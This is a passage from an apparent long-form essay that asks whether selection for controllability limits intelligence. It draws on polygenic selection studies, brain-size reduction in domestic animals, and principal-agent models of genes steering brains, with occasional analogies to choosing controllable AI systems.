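A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant. If people with higher scores have fewer children, the average score should fall over generations.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, found that Icelanders with higher genetic scores for educational attainment had children later and had fewer of them. The effect was stronger in women. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or about 0.03 per 30-year generation.

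Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He estimated that selection was reducing education by about 1.5 months per generation. Time in education rose by far more than that over the twentieth century because social changes had a much larger effect than genetic changes.

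These scores do not measure intelligence, because how long people stay in education also depends on their health, motivation, family income and the schools available to them. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that only about half of the score's association with schooling remained after they accounted for the parents' scores. Much of the rest may reflect the homes that parents provide or differences between social groups, rather than any effect of the variants on the person who carries them.

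The timing of births seems to explain much of the selection. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found that, among about 410,000 British people, polygenic scores associated with more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. The association reversed after controlling for a parent's age at first birth. A long education and a good job make early parenthood more costly, so the same variants could have a different effect where schooling is short or childcare is cheap. The results are therefore weak evidence that intelligence itself discourages people from having children.

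Ancient DNA suggests the opposite trend. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (2024), Akbari, Barton and colleagues analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years and from 6,510 living people. Genetic variants now associated with more schooling, higher incomes and better intelligence test scores became more common over that period.

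Nobody knows how these variants affected farmers 5,000 years ago, when there were no schools or tests. Selection may have favoured them for effects on health, growth or behaviour that happen to be associated with longer schooling today. Small errors in correcting for ancestry can also add up across thousands of variants and look like selection, especially in a region where large migrations repeatedly changed the population.

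## Domestication: breeding for tameness and its effect on the brain

Domestication is the nearest biological case of selection for a controllable mind, because people decide which animals breed and judge them partly by their behaviour. A farmer who breeds from a placid bull and slaughters one that charges is selecting for controllability, much as a developer might when choosing between versions of an AI system. The farmer can reject a bull before it has any calves, whereas natural selection can act on behaviour only through its effects on survival and reproduction.

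If more intelligent animals are harder to control, thousands of years of breeding from the most manageable ones should have made domestic animals less intelligent. Domestic mammals generally have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives, but this doesn't show that they are less intelligent, or that breeding for tameness made their brains smaller.

According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, researchers have defined tameness as reduced fear of humans, a lack of aggressive and defensive reactions, or a weaker response to stress in general. These are all matters of temperament, so an animal could be tame in any of these ways and still solve problems as well as its wild ancestors.

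### Comparing domestic animals with wild ones

*The mammalian brain under domestication* (Balcarcel, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) reviews 62 works on domestic mammals, some published about a century ago. The table gives several of the estimates it collected, all adjusted for body size.

| Animal (year of study) | Domestic sample | Wild sample | Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs (1970) | 116 | 18 | Brain mass | 33.6% |
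| Pigs (1978) | 49 | 58 | Braincase volume | 18.5% |
| Sheep (1978) | 68 | 42 | Braincase volume | 22.8% |
| Horses (1998) | 13 | 10 | Braincase volume | 14.0% |
| Llamas (2021) | 9 | 24 | Brain mass | 15.4% |
| Alpacas (2021) | 8 | 8 | Brain mass | 6.8% |
| Cattle (2021) | 317 | 13 | Braincase volume | 25.6% |

The two pig estimates probably differ because the researchers corrected for body size in different ways. Farm pigs are fatter than wild boar, which makes their brains look too small for their weight. The 1970 study tried to correct for this by subtracting 45 percent of each domestic pig's weight, while the 1978 study used skull length, which fat doesn't affect. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* reports a reduction of 18 percent from 92 adult skulls, so the lower figure looks more reliable.

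The wild animals in these comparisons are often relatives of the domestic animal's ancestors rather than the ancestors themselves. For cats, biologists reported a 25 percent reduction by using European wildcats, but domestic cats descend from African wildcats. Lesch, Kitchener and colleagues (2022), in *Cranial volume and palate length of cats*, filled 102 skulls with glass beads to measure the braincase. For a skull 80 mm long, their statistical model gives these volumes:

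- domestic cat: 28.0 cubic centimetres
- African wildcat: 30.5
- European wildcat: 40.0

The domestic cat's braincase is 30 percent smaller than the European wildcat's but only 8 percent smaller than the African wildcat's. Even the smaller difference is uncertain, because only 6 of the 19 African wildcat skulls measured came from the subspecies that genetic evidence identifies as the domestic cat's ancestor.

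The cattle study doesn't have this problem, because its wild sample consists of aurochs, the extinct ancestors of cattle. Ana Balcarcel's team also compared cattle that differ in how closely they live with people. In The Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021), she explains that bullfighting cattle have no contact with people and are bred for aggression. Park cattle also have little contact with people. Both groups have larger brains than beef cattle, and dairy cattle have the smallest brains. According to *The Genomic Landscape of Cattle*, the reduction in brain size from the aurochs is twice as large in dairy breeds as in fighting breeds.

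*The genomic legacy of aurochs hybridisation in ancient and modern Iberian cattle* estimates aurochs ancestry at 20 to 30 percent across western European breeds, with no more in fighting bulls than in the others, so interbreeding with aurochs probably doesn't explain why fighting cattle have larger brains. The pattern in cattle is therefore good evidence that something about life with people is associated with a smaller brain. Selection for docility may not be the cause, because dairy cows also put far more energy into milk and have less need to look after themselves.

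### Breeding chickens for low fear

Breeding experiments can test the effect of tameness more directly because the tame and fearful lines start from the same stock. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden bred red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for either high or low fear of humans. In *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017) found that after five generations, adult birds from the fearful line had heavier brains than those from the tame line, both in absolute terms and relative to body weight.

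The result was less clear after ten generations. In *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, Katajamaa and Jensen (2020) found that low-fear chicks had smaller brains relative to their bodies, but the difference disappeared when the model accounted for how brain size normally changes with body size. Heavier birds normally have a lower brain-to-body ratio, even if they have more brain tissue.

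The Linköping researchers also crossed the two lines, which shuffles their genes and separates many traits that had occurred together only by chance. *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross* reports that less fearful descendants grew faster and became larger. They also had smaller brains relative to body size, but only among females. Together, the junglefowl studies suggest that selection for tameness can affect brain size, although part of the apparent reduction may come from faster body growth.

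### Tame foxes with more grey matter

The best-known experiment on tameness gave the opposite result. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for friendliness towards people. The founding population had 30 males and 100 females, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In each generation, the researchers bred from only about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females, and sometimes brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding. They also bred a second strain for aggression towards people and kept a third without selecting for behaviour.

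Hecht, Kukekova and colleagues (2021), in *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression*, scanned the brains of 30 male foxes from the tame, aggressive and unselected strains. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the unselected ones. Many of the same regions were larger in both, including the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, which is important in fear. In the Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021), the researchers suggest that rapid evolution of behaviour may at first increase grey matter, whichever behaviour breeders select for.

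The experiment had only one unselected strain, so the other two may appear enlarged only because that strain's grey matter decreased by chance. *Human Social Evolution* also points out that the founding foxes came from stock bred in captivity for about 50 years, so their brains may already have shrunk before the experiment began. Even so, the tame foxes are strong evidence that breeding for tameness doesn't have to make the brain smaller.

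### Dogs

Dogs have brains more than 24 percent smaller than wolves' for their body size. The difference seems to be largely genetic. *The Australian dingo* describes a study of 45 wolves, 22 dogs and 82 crosses between wolves and poodles. The first generation of crosses had brains about 16 percent lighter than wolves' but heavier than poodles'. In the second generation, about 30 percent of the animals had brains as heavy as a wolf's or as light as a poodle's, as expected when genes separate and recombine.

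*The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* (Garamszegi and Kolm, 2024) tested whether dogs have unusually small brains for the dog family by comparing 11 ancient breeds with the brain size predicted from the family's other species. Only three breeds (the akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow) had significantly smaller brains than predicted. On average, the ancient breeds' brains were about 21 percent smaller than predicted, while those of the common raccoon dog, a wild species that hibernates, were about 44 percent smaller. A long season without food may therefore limit brain size more than domestication does.

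Dog breeds of similar weight can have brains of very different sizes. A Greenland sled dog and a greyhound both weigh about 31 kg, but in Garamszegi and Kolm's data the greyhound's brain is 59 percent larger (103 ml against 65 ml). An earlier analysis they cite found that the job a breed was developed for had no effect on its relative brain size. If selection for obedience had shrunk the brain, one might expect breeds that work closely with people to differ from the others.

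The timing also casts doubt on the idea that taming wolves quickly shrank their brains. Dogs have lived with people for at least 15,000 years. *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established* (Cucchi, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 prehistoric wolves and dogs with 185 modern ones. "Protodogs", which some researchers consider early dogs, had brains no smaller than those of wolves from the same period, and one from 35,000 years ago had a slightly larger brain for its size. By 5,000 years ago, dogs' brains were 46 percent smaller. However, protodogs may have been wolves, and the sample can't show what happened in the 10,000 years after domestication was under way.

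### When domestic animals go wild

*Getting Back to Nature* reports that most studies have found no increase in brain size over the generations in feral animals. An increase would be expected if relaxed living conditions keep domestic brains small. However, dingoes, which have lived wild in Australia for at least 3,000 years, have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar body size. Other feral animals may have had too little time to evolve larger brains, or may lack the genetic variation to do so.

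American mink seem to be an exception. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, measured 292 skulls from wild mink in North America, farm mink in Poland and feral mink descended from farm animals. They divided braincase volume by the cube of skull length. By this measure, farm males' braincases were 23 percent smaller than those of wild males, and feral males had regained most of the difference in little more than 40 generations.

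The recovery came almost entirely from a change in body size. Farm mink are large because breeders want more fur. In males, the change from wild to farm animals was:

braincase volume: 1.14 times as large

skull length cubed: (73.9 / 64.5)³ = 1.50 times as large

relative braincase volume: 1.14 / 1.50 = 0.76

Farm males therefore have more space for the brain than wild males. When mink escaped, their descendants' skulls became shorter while the braincase stayed almost exactly the same size. Whether domestication reduced mink brains relative to body size depends on how much brain size normally increases with body size in mink. Within a species, larger individuals often have only slightly larger brains, so the 14 percent increase may be about what we would expect for the farm males' larger bodies.

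### Fear, vigilance and food

Domestic species such as pigs and cattle have smaller brains than their wild relatives even after allowing for body size. Balcarcel attributes the smaller brains of domestic mammals mainly to a reduction in the region that processes fear and aggression. That reduction could help explain why the animals are calmer, but it can't easily explain the whole loss in brain size. If a fear region made up 2 percent of the brain, losing all of it would shrink the brain by only 2 percent. *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* reports that the reductions in domestic mammals and birds also affect regions for smell, sight, hearing and movement. In the Russian foxes, the amygdala, which is involved in fear, was larger in the tame strain. Tame foxes also release less of the stress hormone cortisol, as *Being a Dog* describes, so an animal can become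 calmer through hormonal changes without losing brain tissue.

The losses in sensory regions fit a reduced need for vigilance. People protect and feed domestic animals, so an animal with poorer hearing or a weaker sense of smell can still leave as many young as one with sharper senses. Homing pigeons support this explanation, because they have to find their way over long distances and some of their brain regions are larger than the same regions in wild pigeons.

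The effect of food is harder to predict. A steady, plentiful supply makes a large brain easier to fuel, so on its own it should favour larger brains in domestic animals, unless breeders also select for something else that uses a lot of energy, such as rapid growth or milk. Wild boar raised in captivity had slightly larger brains than free-living ones, and feral pigs in Australia, where food and water are often scarce, had smaller brains than domestic pigs.

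In *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication*, Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2022) suggest that as cats adapted to the food around human settlements, they may have evolved longer guts and compensated for the energy these use by having smaller brains. The junglefowl don't fit this explanation well, because Agnvall and colleagues found that the low-fear birds, which had the smaller brains, also had smaller hearts, livers and spleens for their body weight.

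### Are tame animals less intelligent?

Tests of learning don't show a general decline in domestic animals. Pohle and colleagues cite work in which domestic rats and dogs did better than their wild counterparts on social cognition, learning and memory. WGBH's *Wassup sheep he asked* (2014) also mentions tests in which laboratory rats did better than wild ones.

Tests that compare wild and domestic animals may favour the tame ones, because a frightened animal can fail a test it is able to pass. Suppose wild and domestic rats both solve a puzzle 80 percent of the time when they try, but half of the wild rats hide in a corner instead of trying. Only 40 percent of the wild rats will succeed, so they will look half as able as the domestic rats. Tests that involve people have a similar bias, because an animal that watches the experimenter can pick up cues that a wild animal misses. But an animal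 used to human help may give up sooner on a puzzle it has to solve alone.

Katajamaa and Jensen's experiment shows that fear and learning are hard to separate. They exposed junglefowl chicks twice to something frightening but harmless. Low-fear chicks reacted less the second time, while high-fear chicks reacted much like chicks that had never encountered it. The low-fear chicks may have learned better, or both groups may have learned equally well but the high-fear chicks were too frightened to show it.

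A fairer comparison would be to raise tame and wild-type animals in the same conditions, let them get used to the equipment, and leave them alone with several kinds of problem. Without such tests, the smaller brains of domestic animals are weak evidence of lower general intelligence, because the missing tissue may have handled the senses, movement or fear.

### How to detect selection against intelligence

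Breeders could reduce intelligence without directly selecting against it. In the imaginary herd below, clever animals are more likely to be restless, and breeders select only for calmness.

| | Clever animals | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are calm | 30% | 60% |
| Share of calm animals that breed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of restless animals that breed | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all animals that breed | 19% | 28% |

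If cleverness is heritable, the herd will become less clever, even though a calm, clever animal is as likely to breed as any other calm animal. Skulls can't reveal whether this happened, because they don't record which animals breeders rejected. Researchers would need to test young animals before the breeders made their choice, and then estimate:

chance of breeding = a + b₁ × calmness + b₂ × problem-solving ability

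A negative b₂ would mean that, among equally calm animals, breeders tended to reject the better problem-solvers. The measure of calmness should include only fear and aggression. If it also included how easily a farmer can keep an animal in its pen, the calculation would hide the effect that matters most to the control hypothesis. A friendly goat that learns to open gates is hard to control because of its intelligence, and a farmer may choose not to breed from it for that reason.

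A breeding experiment could test the same idea in reverse. Researchers would breed several lines for problem-solving while keeping fear and aggression at the level of unselected lines, then measure how often the animals escaped, evaded their handlers or ignored their training. If the better problem-solvers were harder to manage than their unselected counterparts in every pair of lines, and breeders who didn't know the test scores chose fewer of them, that would be direct evidence that selection for controllability works against intelligence.

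## How genes steer a brain that makes its own decisions

Natural selection changes how common different genes are over many generations, but a gazelle that sees a lion has to decide within seconds whether to run. Genes can influence that decision only through the nervous system they helped build before the lion appeared.

Genes influence behavior partly through reflexes, which link a stimulus directly to a response, as when an animal flinches from pain. Drives such as hunger and thirst make some outcomes rewarding but leave the animal to find a way to reach them, and inherited learning rules make it repeat whatever brought a reward. Unlike an animal with only reflexes, which is limited to responses that helped its ancestors, an animal with drives and learning rules can do things that no ancestor did, including things that leave it with fewer young.

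The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* uses fatty food as an example. Most animals can't foresee that eating fat now will make their young more likely to survive the winter. But if animals that like fat leave more offspring, a liking for fat will spread. The reward comes within seconds of eating, so the animal doesn't need to know anything about winter.

### Short and long leashes

Biologists often write as if genes had interests, though genes don't want anything. "Serving the genes" means behaving in ways that lead to more copies of them in later generations. Richard Dawkins popularised this way of writing in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he calls genes replicators and bodies the vehicles that carry them. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich quotes Dawkins's description of genes as sealed inside "gigantic lumbering robots" and manipulating the outside world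 "by remote control".

Stanovich compares this control to a leash, which is short in simple organisms and long in complex ones. Susan Blackmore explains the comparison in a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*. A bacterium's genes may specify exactly how the cell behaves in given circumstances, much as a driver controls a car. NASA's engineers couldn't drive a Mars explorer like this because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so they gave it general goals and enough flexibility to pursue them. Genes have even less control than the engineers, who can send new instructions the next day, because an animal has to manage with the genes it inherited.

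When genes control behavior only loosely, a person's interests can diverge from those of their genes. Stanovich groups hunger, thirst, sexual responses and some built-in ways of reasoning as "the autonomous set of systems". He argues that people can override these systems by thinking carefully, for example when they decide to eat less sugar. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he restates the idea in terms of fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and argues that people need System 2 to make sure that the goals they pursue are their own.

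According to Blackmore, Stanovich thinks sociobiologists overestimated how tightly genes control behavior, and that some evolutionary psychologists make the same mistake when they explain apparent errors of reasoning as adaptations. His account explains how a conflict between people and their genes could arise, but it doesn't measure how often careful thought leads to fewer offspring. Overriding a drive can also help reproduction. For example, a parent who eats less sugar may live longer and raise more children.

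### Genes as principal, brain as agent

Economists call the difficulty of controlling someone who makes decisions on your behalf a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who knows things the principal doesn't. In the usual example, a firm's owner can see the profits but not how hard the manager works, so the owner designs a contract that rewards the manager when the firm does well. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits the economist Ken Binmore with applying this idea to evolution, with nature as the principal and the individual as the agent.

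The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee uses the same comparison in his book *Birth of Intelligence*, with genes as the principal and the brain as the agent. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), he says the comparison can explain why learning emerged as a way to resolve a conflict of interests between genes and the brain. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021) describes Lee's account as two loops. Natural selection changes bodies and inborn abilities over generations in the slow outer loop, while each animal learns during its own life in the fast inner loop. Its young don't inherit what it learned.

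Genes lose some control over behaviour when the brain makes its own decisions, because it can pursue rewards that don't help its genes replicate, as in addiction. Lee argues that genes still constrain the brain, since selection would eliminate brains whose choices stopped their own genes from replicating.

This elimination can be slow, and it works only on inherited differences. If an inherited tendency reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1 percent, its ratio to the alternative would still be about 37 percent of its starting value after 100 generations (0.99^100 = 0.37). For humans, with generations of 30 years, that would take 3,000 years. Selection can therefore maintain brains that generally promote reproduction, even while many individuals do things that reduce it.

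The comparison with a firm is also imperfect. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that selection can shape what an individual enjoys, which is far more power than an owner has over a manager. But an owner can tell the manager useful facts, while genes have no simple way to give a brain the facts that generations of selection have, in effect, tested, and this limit helps explain why animals have drives.

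### Why eating is rewarding in itself

Natural selection depends on descendants, so it seems odd that animals want food or sex for their own sake. An animal that wanted only descendants, and understood how to get them, would still eat whenever eating helped it have them. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) uses a mathematical model to explain why animals have these other desires.

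In the model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its chance of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, so the true advantage of accepting is:

D = p − q

The animal doesn't know D. It has only an estimate, d, based on imperfect signals such as how plentiful game seems to be. Suppose that success gives it a reward of 1 and that the act of eating gives it a further reward of y. It will accept when:

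y + d > 0

The direct reward y therefore sets how bad the option has to look before the animal refuses it. The best value of y depends on the borderline cases, where d = −y and the animal could go either way. If eating in those cases is helpful on average, a slightly stronger drive to eat would improve the animal's chances. If it is harmful on average, a slightly weaker drive would. The reward is at its best when neither change would help:

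E(D | d = −y) = 0

E(D | d) is the average true advantage on all the occasions when the animal's estimate is d. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that this average never falls as the estimate rises. For example, suppose that:

E(D | d) = 0.05 + 0.5d

Putting −y in place of d and setting the result to zero gives:

0.05 − 0.5y = 0

y = 0.1

The table shows what this reward changes.

| Animal's estimate (d) | Average true advantage | Choice if y = 0 | Choice if y = 0.1 |
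|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Eats | Eats |
| −0.02 | 0.04 | Refuses | Eats |
| −0.06 | 0.02 | Refuses | Eats |
| −0.20 | −0.05 | Refuses | Refuses |

Without the direct reward, the animal would refuse food whenever eating looked slightly harmful, even though eating would help in many of those cases. Hunger corrects this mistake. If the animal's judgement were perfect, E(D | d) would equal d and the best value of y would be zero, so the animal would need no drive to eat beyond its interest in success.

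The direct reward corrects for how the animal misjudges eating in borderline cases, the only ones where a small push changes its choice. The reward doesn't measure how valuable food is or how badly the animal misjudges food on average. Suppose the animal's average estimate of the advantage of eating is 0.3. The average true advantage is then 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, so the animal overrates eating on average. It still benefits from an extra push to eat because it underrates eating in borderline cases.

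The best reward is larger when the animal's estimates carry less information. If the average true advantage were 0.05 + 0.1d, the best y would be 0.5, and the animal would refuse food only if it believed eating would lower its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as a human example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but the urge to blink soon becomes too strong to resist, presumably because they have rarely had good reasons not to blink.

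### Why selection doesn't supply the facts instead

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection could in principle improve an animal's beliefs instead of changing its goals, but that this is much harder. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour whichever taste works best, however complicated the reason. To get the same result through knowledge, the brain would need inborn knowledge of vitamin A, how it affects each part of the body and how each of those effects influences reproduction. People seem to have some inborn knowledge of grammar, but a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands.

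An animal also cannot learn everything it needs within its own life. Many years of plentiful food are poor evidence that there will be no famine next year, but a change in where prey migrate may be good evidence about next year's hunting. The ideal animal would learn quickly about migration and slowly about famine, but it would have to know in advance how quickly to learn about each.

Samuelson and Swinkels model this limit by having the animal use a single rule to interpret every signal. Real brains are less crude, but the argument holds as long as an animal meets more kinds of situation than it has specialised ways of interpreting them.

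The same limit could explain temptation. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but misjudge the danger of passing up a steak within reach. Suppose the best direct reward is 0.02 for a steak the hunter still has to catch and 0.1 for one at hand. A single reward for eating steak can't be right in both situations. A reward of 0.02 for eating, combined with a loss of 0.08 for leaving a visible steak uneaten, gives the right incentive in both. On this account, people who put cashews away before dinner are avoiding the loss from leaving visible food uneaten, which helped their ancestors make better decisions.

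### What if the animal knows more?

Another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples lets us compare direct rewards with better information. An animal can accept or reject an option. Its chance of success if it accepts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows this chance exactly. Its chance of success if it rejects is always one third, but the animal doesn't know this, and its guess is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best direct reward for accepting is then one third. The table gives the overall success rates under these assumptions, and also includes an animal that knows its true chance of success if it rejects.

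| Does the animal know the chance from rejecting? | Direct reward for accepting | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 50.0% |
| No | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Yes | 0 | 55.6% |
| Yes | 1/3 | 50.0% |

The direct reward recovers less than half of what the animal loses through ignorance. The animal does best when it is fully informed and values only success. This matches Samuelson and Swinkels's general result that an agent that fully understands the world does best if it values only descendants.

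In the last row, the animal has become well informed but keeps the old drive. It accepts every option, because even a worthless one brings a reward of one third, so it does no better than the ignorant animal with no drive. The inherited reward causes the harm, which would disappear if selection reduced that reward to zero.

This model has limited bearing on the control hypothesis because its direct rewards make up for what the animal doesn't know, rather than restrain an intelligent animal that would otherwise pursue something else. The animal inherits both of its goals, success and the act itself, and can't acquire new ones. The model therefore estimates how much the animal loses through ignorance, not whether greater intelligence makes an animal more likely to abandon reproduction.

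### Robson's argument from novel surroundings

Genes can specify drives in such detail, but they don't specify the behaviour too. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that this is because local conditions change too fast. Fruit has been nourishing for millions of years, but the best tree this week may be bare next week. Selection can therefore build in a liking for fruit, but the individual has to find out which trees have it.

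Animals can be good at learning which choice brings more food. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to find out which source was better, and their total came within 5 percent of the theoretical maximum.

A list of inherited preferences is also much shorter than a list of instructions. To choose between any two of 100 foods, an animal with fixed responses would need one for each of the 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. An animal that attaches a value to each food needs only 100 values and a way to compare them. Robson compares such values to the scores used by the chess computer Deep Blue, which couldn't calculate every game to its end and instead scored the positions it reached after looking a limited number of moves ahead. Hunger and pain may similarly stand in for consequences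 too distant for an animal to work out.

An animal that judged its choices only by how many young they produced would have too little experience to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the odds reversed. An individual tries each once, commits to whichever produced more, and chooses at random if they tie:

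chance that A produces more = 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

chance of a tie = 4/9

chance of committing to A = 4/9 + 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/3

An individual that has to experiment therefore commits to the worse option one time in three. Individuals with an inherited preference for A never make this mistake. After the trials, they average 5/3 offspring each, compared with 14/9 for experimenters. Over ten generations, that difference would roughly halve the number of experimenters relative to the others.

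Rayo and Robson extend the argument by showing that, under certain conditions, an individual that values offspring and also gets a direct reward for particular actions will choose exactly as if it had both its own local knowledge and the knowledge built up by selection. For example, people aren't born knowing that a mate's immune compatibility with them affects their children's health, but compatible mates seem to smell better to them.

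This result is more optimistic than Samuelson and Swinkels's because Rayo and Robson let selection tailor the rewards much more precisely. It also assumes that the features of the environment relevant to those rewards stay the same. Rayo and Robson think their mechanism suited hunter-gatherers, but they cite modern birth rates, which fell as incomes rose, as evidence that people will have fewer children in exchange for other things they value.

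### Is general problem-solving less reliable?

Robson's argument explains why it helps to let an individual make decisions. Burkart and colleagues emphasise the risk that an individual never learns a useful skill, which makes general problem-solving a far less reliable way to improve fitness than specialised abilities. A specialised memory for hidden food stores where food is hidden in every generation, but genes don't fix what a general learner will learn.

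When the same problem recurs for many generations, selection should favour a specialised solution, often called a module. Modules are usually quick and need little effort. They may also be easier to evolve, since selection can change one without disturbing the others, although Burkart and colleagues cite researchers who dispute this. General intelligence should do better where conditions are unpredictable.

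A simple calculation combines this argument with Robson's. Suppose an inherited response is right 95 percent of the time in familiar conditions but only 20 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones, while a general learner finds the right response 70 percent of the time in both. If s is the share of conditions that are familiar, the inherited response does better when:

0.95s + 0.20(1 − s) > 0.70

s > 2/3

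If the energy needed for the learner's larger brain reduced its success by another 10 percentage points, the inherited response would be more successful whenever more than about 53 percent of conditions were familiar. Low reliability and high energy use both reduce the advantage of general intelligence, even if the learner never pursues anything unrelated to reproduction.

A general learner could be unreliable in two ways. A young ape may never work out how to open a nut. Another may open nuts easily but spend the time it saves on something that doesn't help it survive or reproduce. Burkart and colleagues' argument applies most clearly to the first case, but only the second would support the control hypothesis.

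The line between specialised and general abilities is also less clear than the calculation suggests. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically, from secondary modules, which an animal builds by practising a skill until it becomes automatic. A practised skill can look inborn, so a fast and reliable response isn't good evidence that genes fixed its content.

### Miller's case for many separate drives

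The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that natural selection has kept brains serving reproduction by giving animals many separate drives. Animals have different rewards, fears and learning rules for dealing with food, mates, predators, disease and social rivals. As far as Miller knows, no animal's brain contains a system that represents its total fitness and works to maximise it.

Miller thinks the main reason is that the signs of future reproductive success are too unreliable and arrive too late to guide learning, not that brains lack computing power. The young of many species take months or years to grow up, and many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. A single measure of fitness would also be vulnerable to harmful mutations, to deception by other animals and to the animal itself, which might find ways to feel successful without reproducing.

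A computer simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991 shows how selection can shape drives. Each simulated creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. The creatures inherited both networks, but only the action network could change through learning. In the first generations, most creatures had poor ratings, so learning made them better at harmful things, such as approaching predators. Creatures whose ratings happened to favour what helped them survive left more offspring, and after many generations learning mostly improved their chances of survival.

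The simulation supports Miller's claim that selection can produce useful rewards without giving an animal any concept of fitness. It is weaker evidence that the rewards have to be numerous and separate. A hungry gazelle near a lion has reason both to graze and to run, but it can't do both at once. Even an animal with many drives therefore needs some part of its brain to weigh them against each other.

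Miller also stresses that living species are the survivors of a vast number of failures, in which animals died because their brains rewarded the wrong things. This is a good reason not to judge the method only by the animals alive today. But natural selection works by trial and error on easy and hard problems alike, so we can't tell from the number of failures how hard it is to design good drives.

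Miller agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels that drives make up for missing information, but he doubts that an animal could ever get enough information to do without drives. Avoiding incest is one of his best examples. Mating with a close relative reduces the health of later generations, but most animals can't learn this from observation. Selection could still favour an aversion to such matings, because animals that had it left healthier descendants.

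## Does loss of control limit the evolution of intelligence?

Selection can produce an innate aversion to incest, but not an innate response to something no ancestor encountered. Intelligent animals probably encounter more of these novelties than other animals, partly because they create them. They can find new things to want and new ways to satisfy old drives. According to the control hypothesis, the resulting loss of offspring eventually outweighs the benefit of extra intelligence, and selection stops favouring it.

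Several writers have proposed that intelligence limits itself, but they disagree about how it does harm. Some of their proposals do not involve genes losing control of behaviour.

### Value drift

The most direct version of the argument is in *AI self-improvement is possible*, an essay by a writer who uses the name bhauth. bhauth argues that growing up slowly is a serious disadvantage, so the human brain must need the time for something. Children take longer to learn to walk than other young animals, but human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of our size, so longer chains of neurons probably don't explain the delay. bhauth infers that human minds partly build themselves, with simple inherited systems producing more capable ones.

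This process could change what a person pursues. Adults have different values from children, and people knowingly do things that will change their values, such as going to college or having a child. bhauth thinks humans drift much further than other animals, and gives the example of smart people who make model trains or complex computer games instead of having children. In *human intelligence may be alignment limited*, bhauth proposes that this drift limits how far human minds can improve themselves.

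Something must limit drift from inherited goals, or people would hardly reproduce. bhauth suggests that simpler mental systems monitor the more capable ones and can overrule them. For example, a woman on a diet may eat a cake put in front of her even though she has decided not to. The system that makes her hungry must have access to what she knows, because she wouldn't try to eat a cake she knew was plastic. But people can deceive these systems, as smokers do when they trick themselves into smoking less. The monitoring systems can keep behaviour tied to inherited goals only if they drift less than the systems they monitor.

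This account of how genes could lose control is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. The brain's energy use could explain the long childhood instead, as Kuzawa and colleagues argue. bhauth also doesn't measure drift in any species. Other animals may simply lack the opportunity to neglect reproduction for pursuits such as model trains.

Geoffrey Miller, whose case for many separate drives appears above, describes how control can be lost without a change in values. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), he argues that minds respond to signs of reproductive success, such as tasty food and attractive mates, and that technology can supply these signs without the success. People who eat junk food or watch pornography are following inherited drives. Miller suggests that most technological species gradually die out because they spend more on their pleasures and less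 on their children, which would explain why we haven't heard from any aliens.

### Fighting, illness and cheating

Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, asks why human intelligence evolved only once when wings evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He defines human intelligence as the kind that makes advanced technological societies possible. He doesn't think the physical obstacles are large enough to explain its rarity. The human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain, and changing the activity of a single gene in mice produces a primate-like increase in the cells that make neurons. Tool use is also common, with more than 120 reported cases in 104 species of birds.

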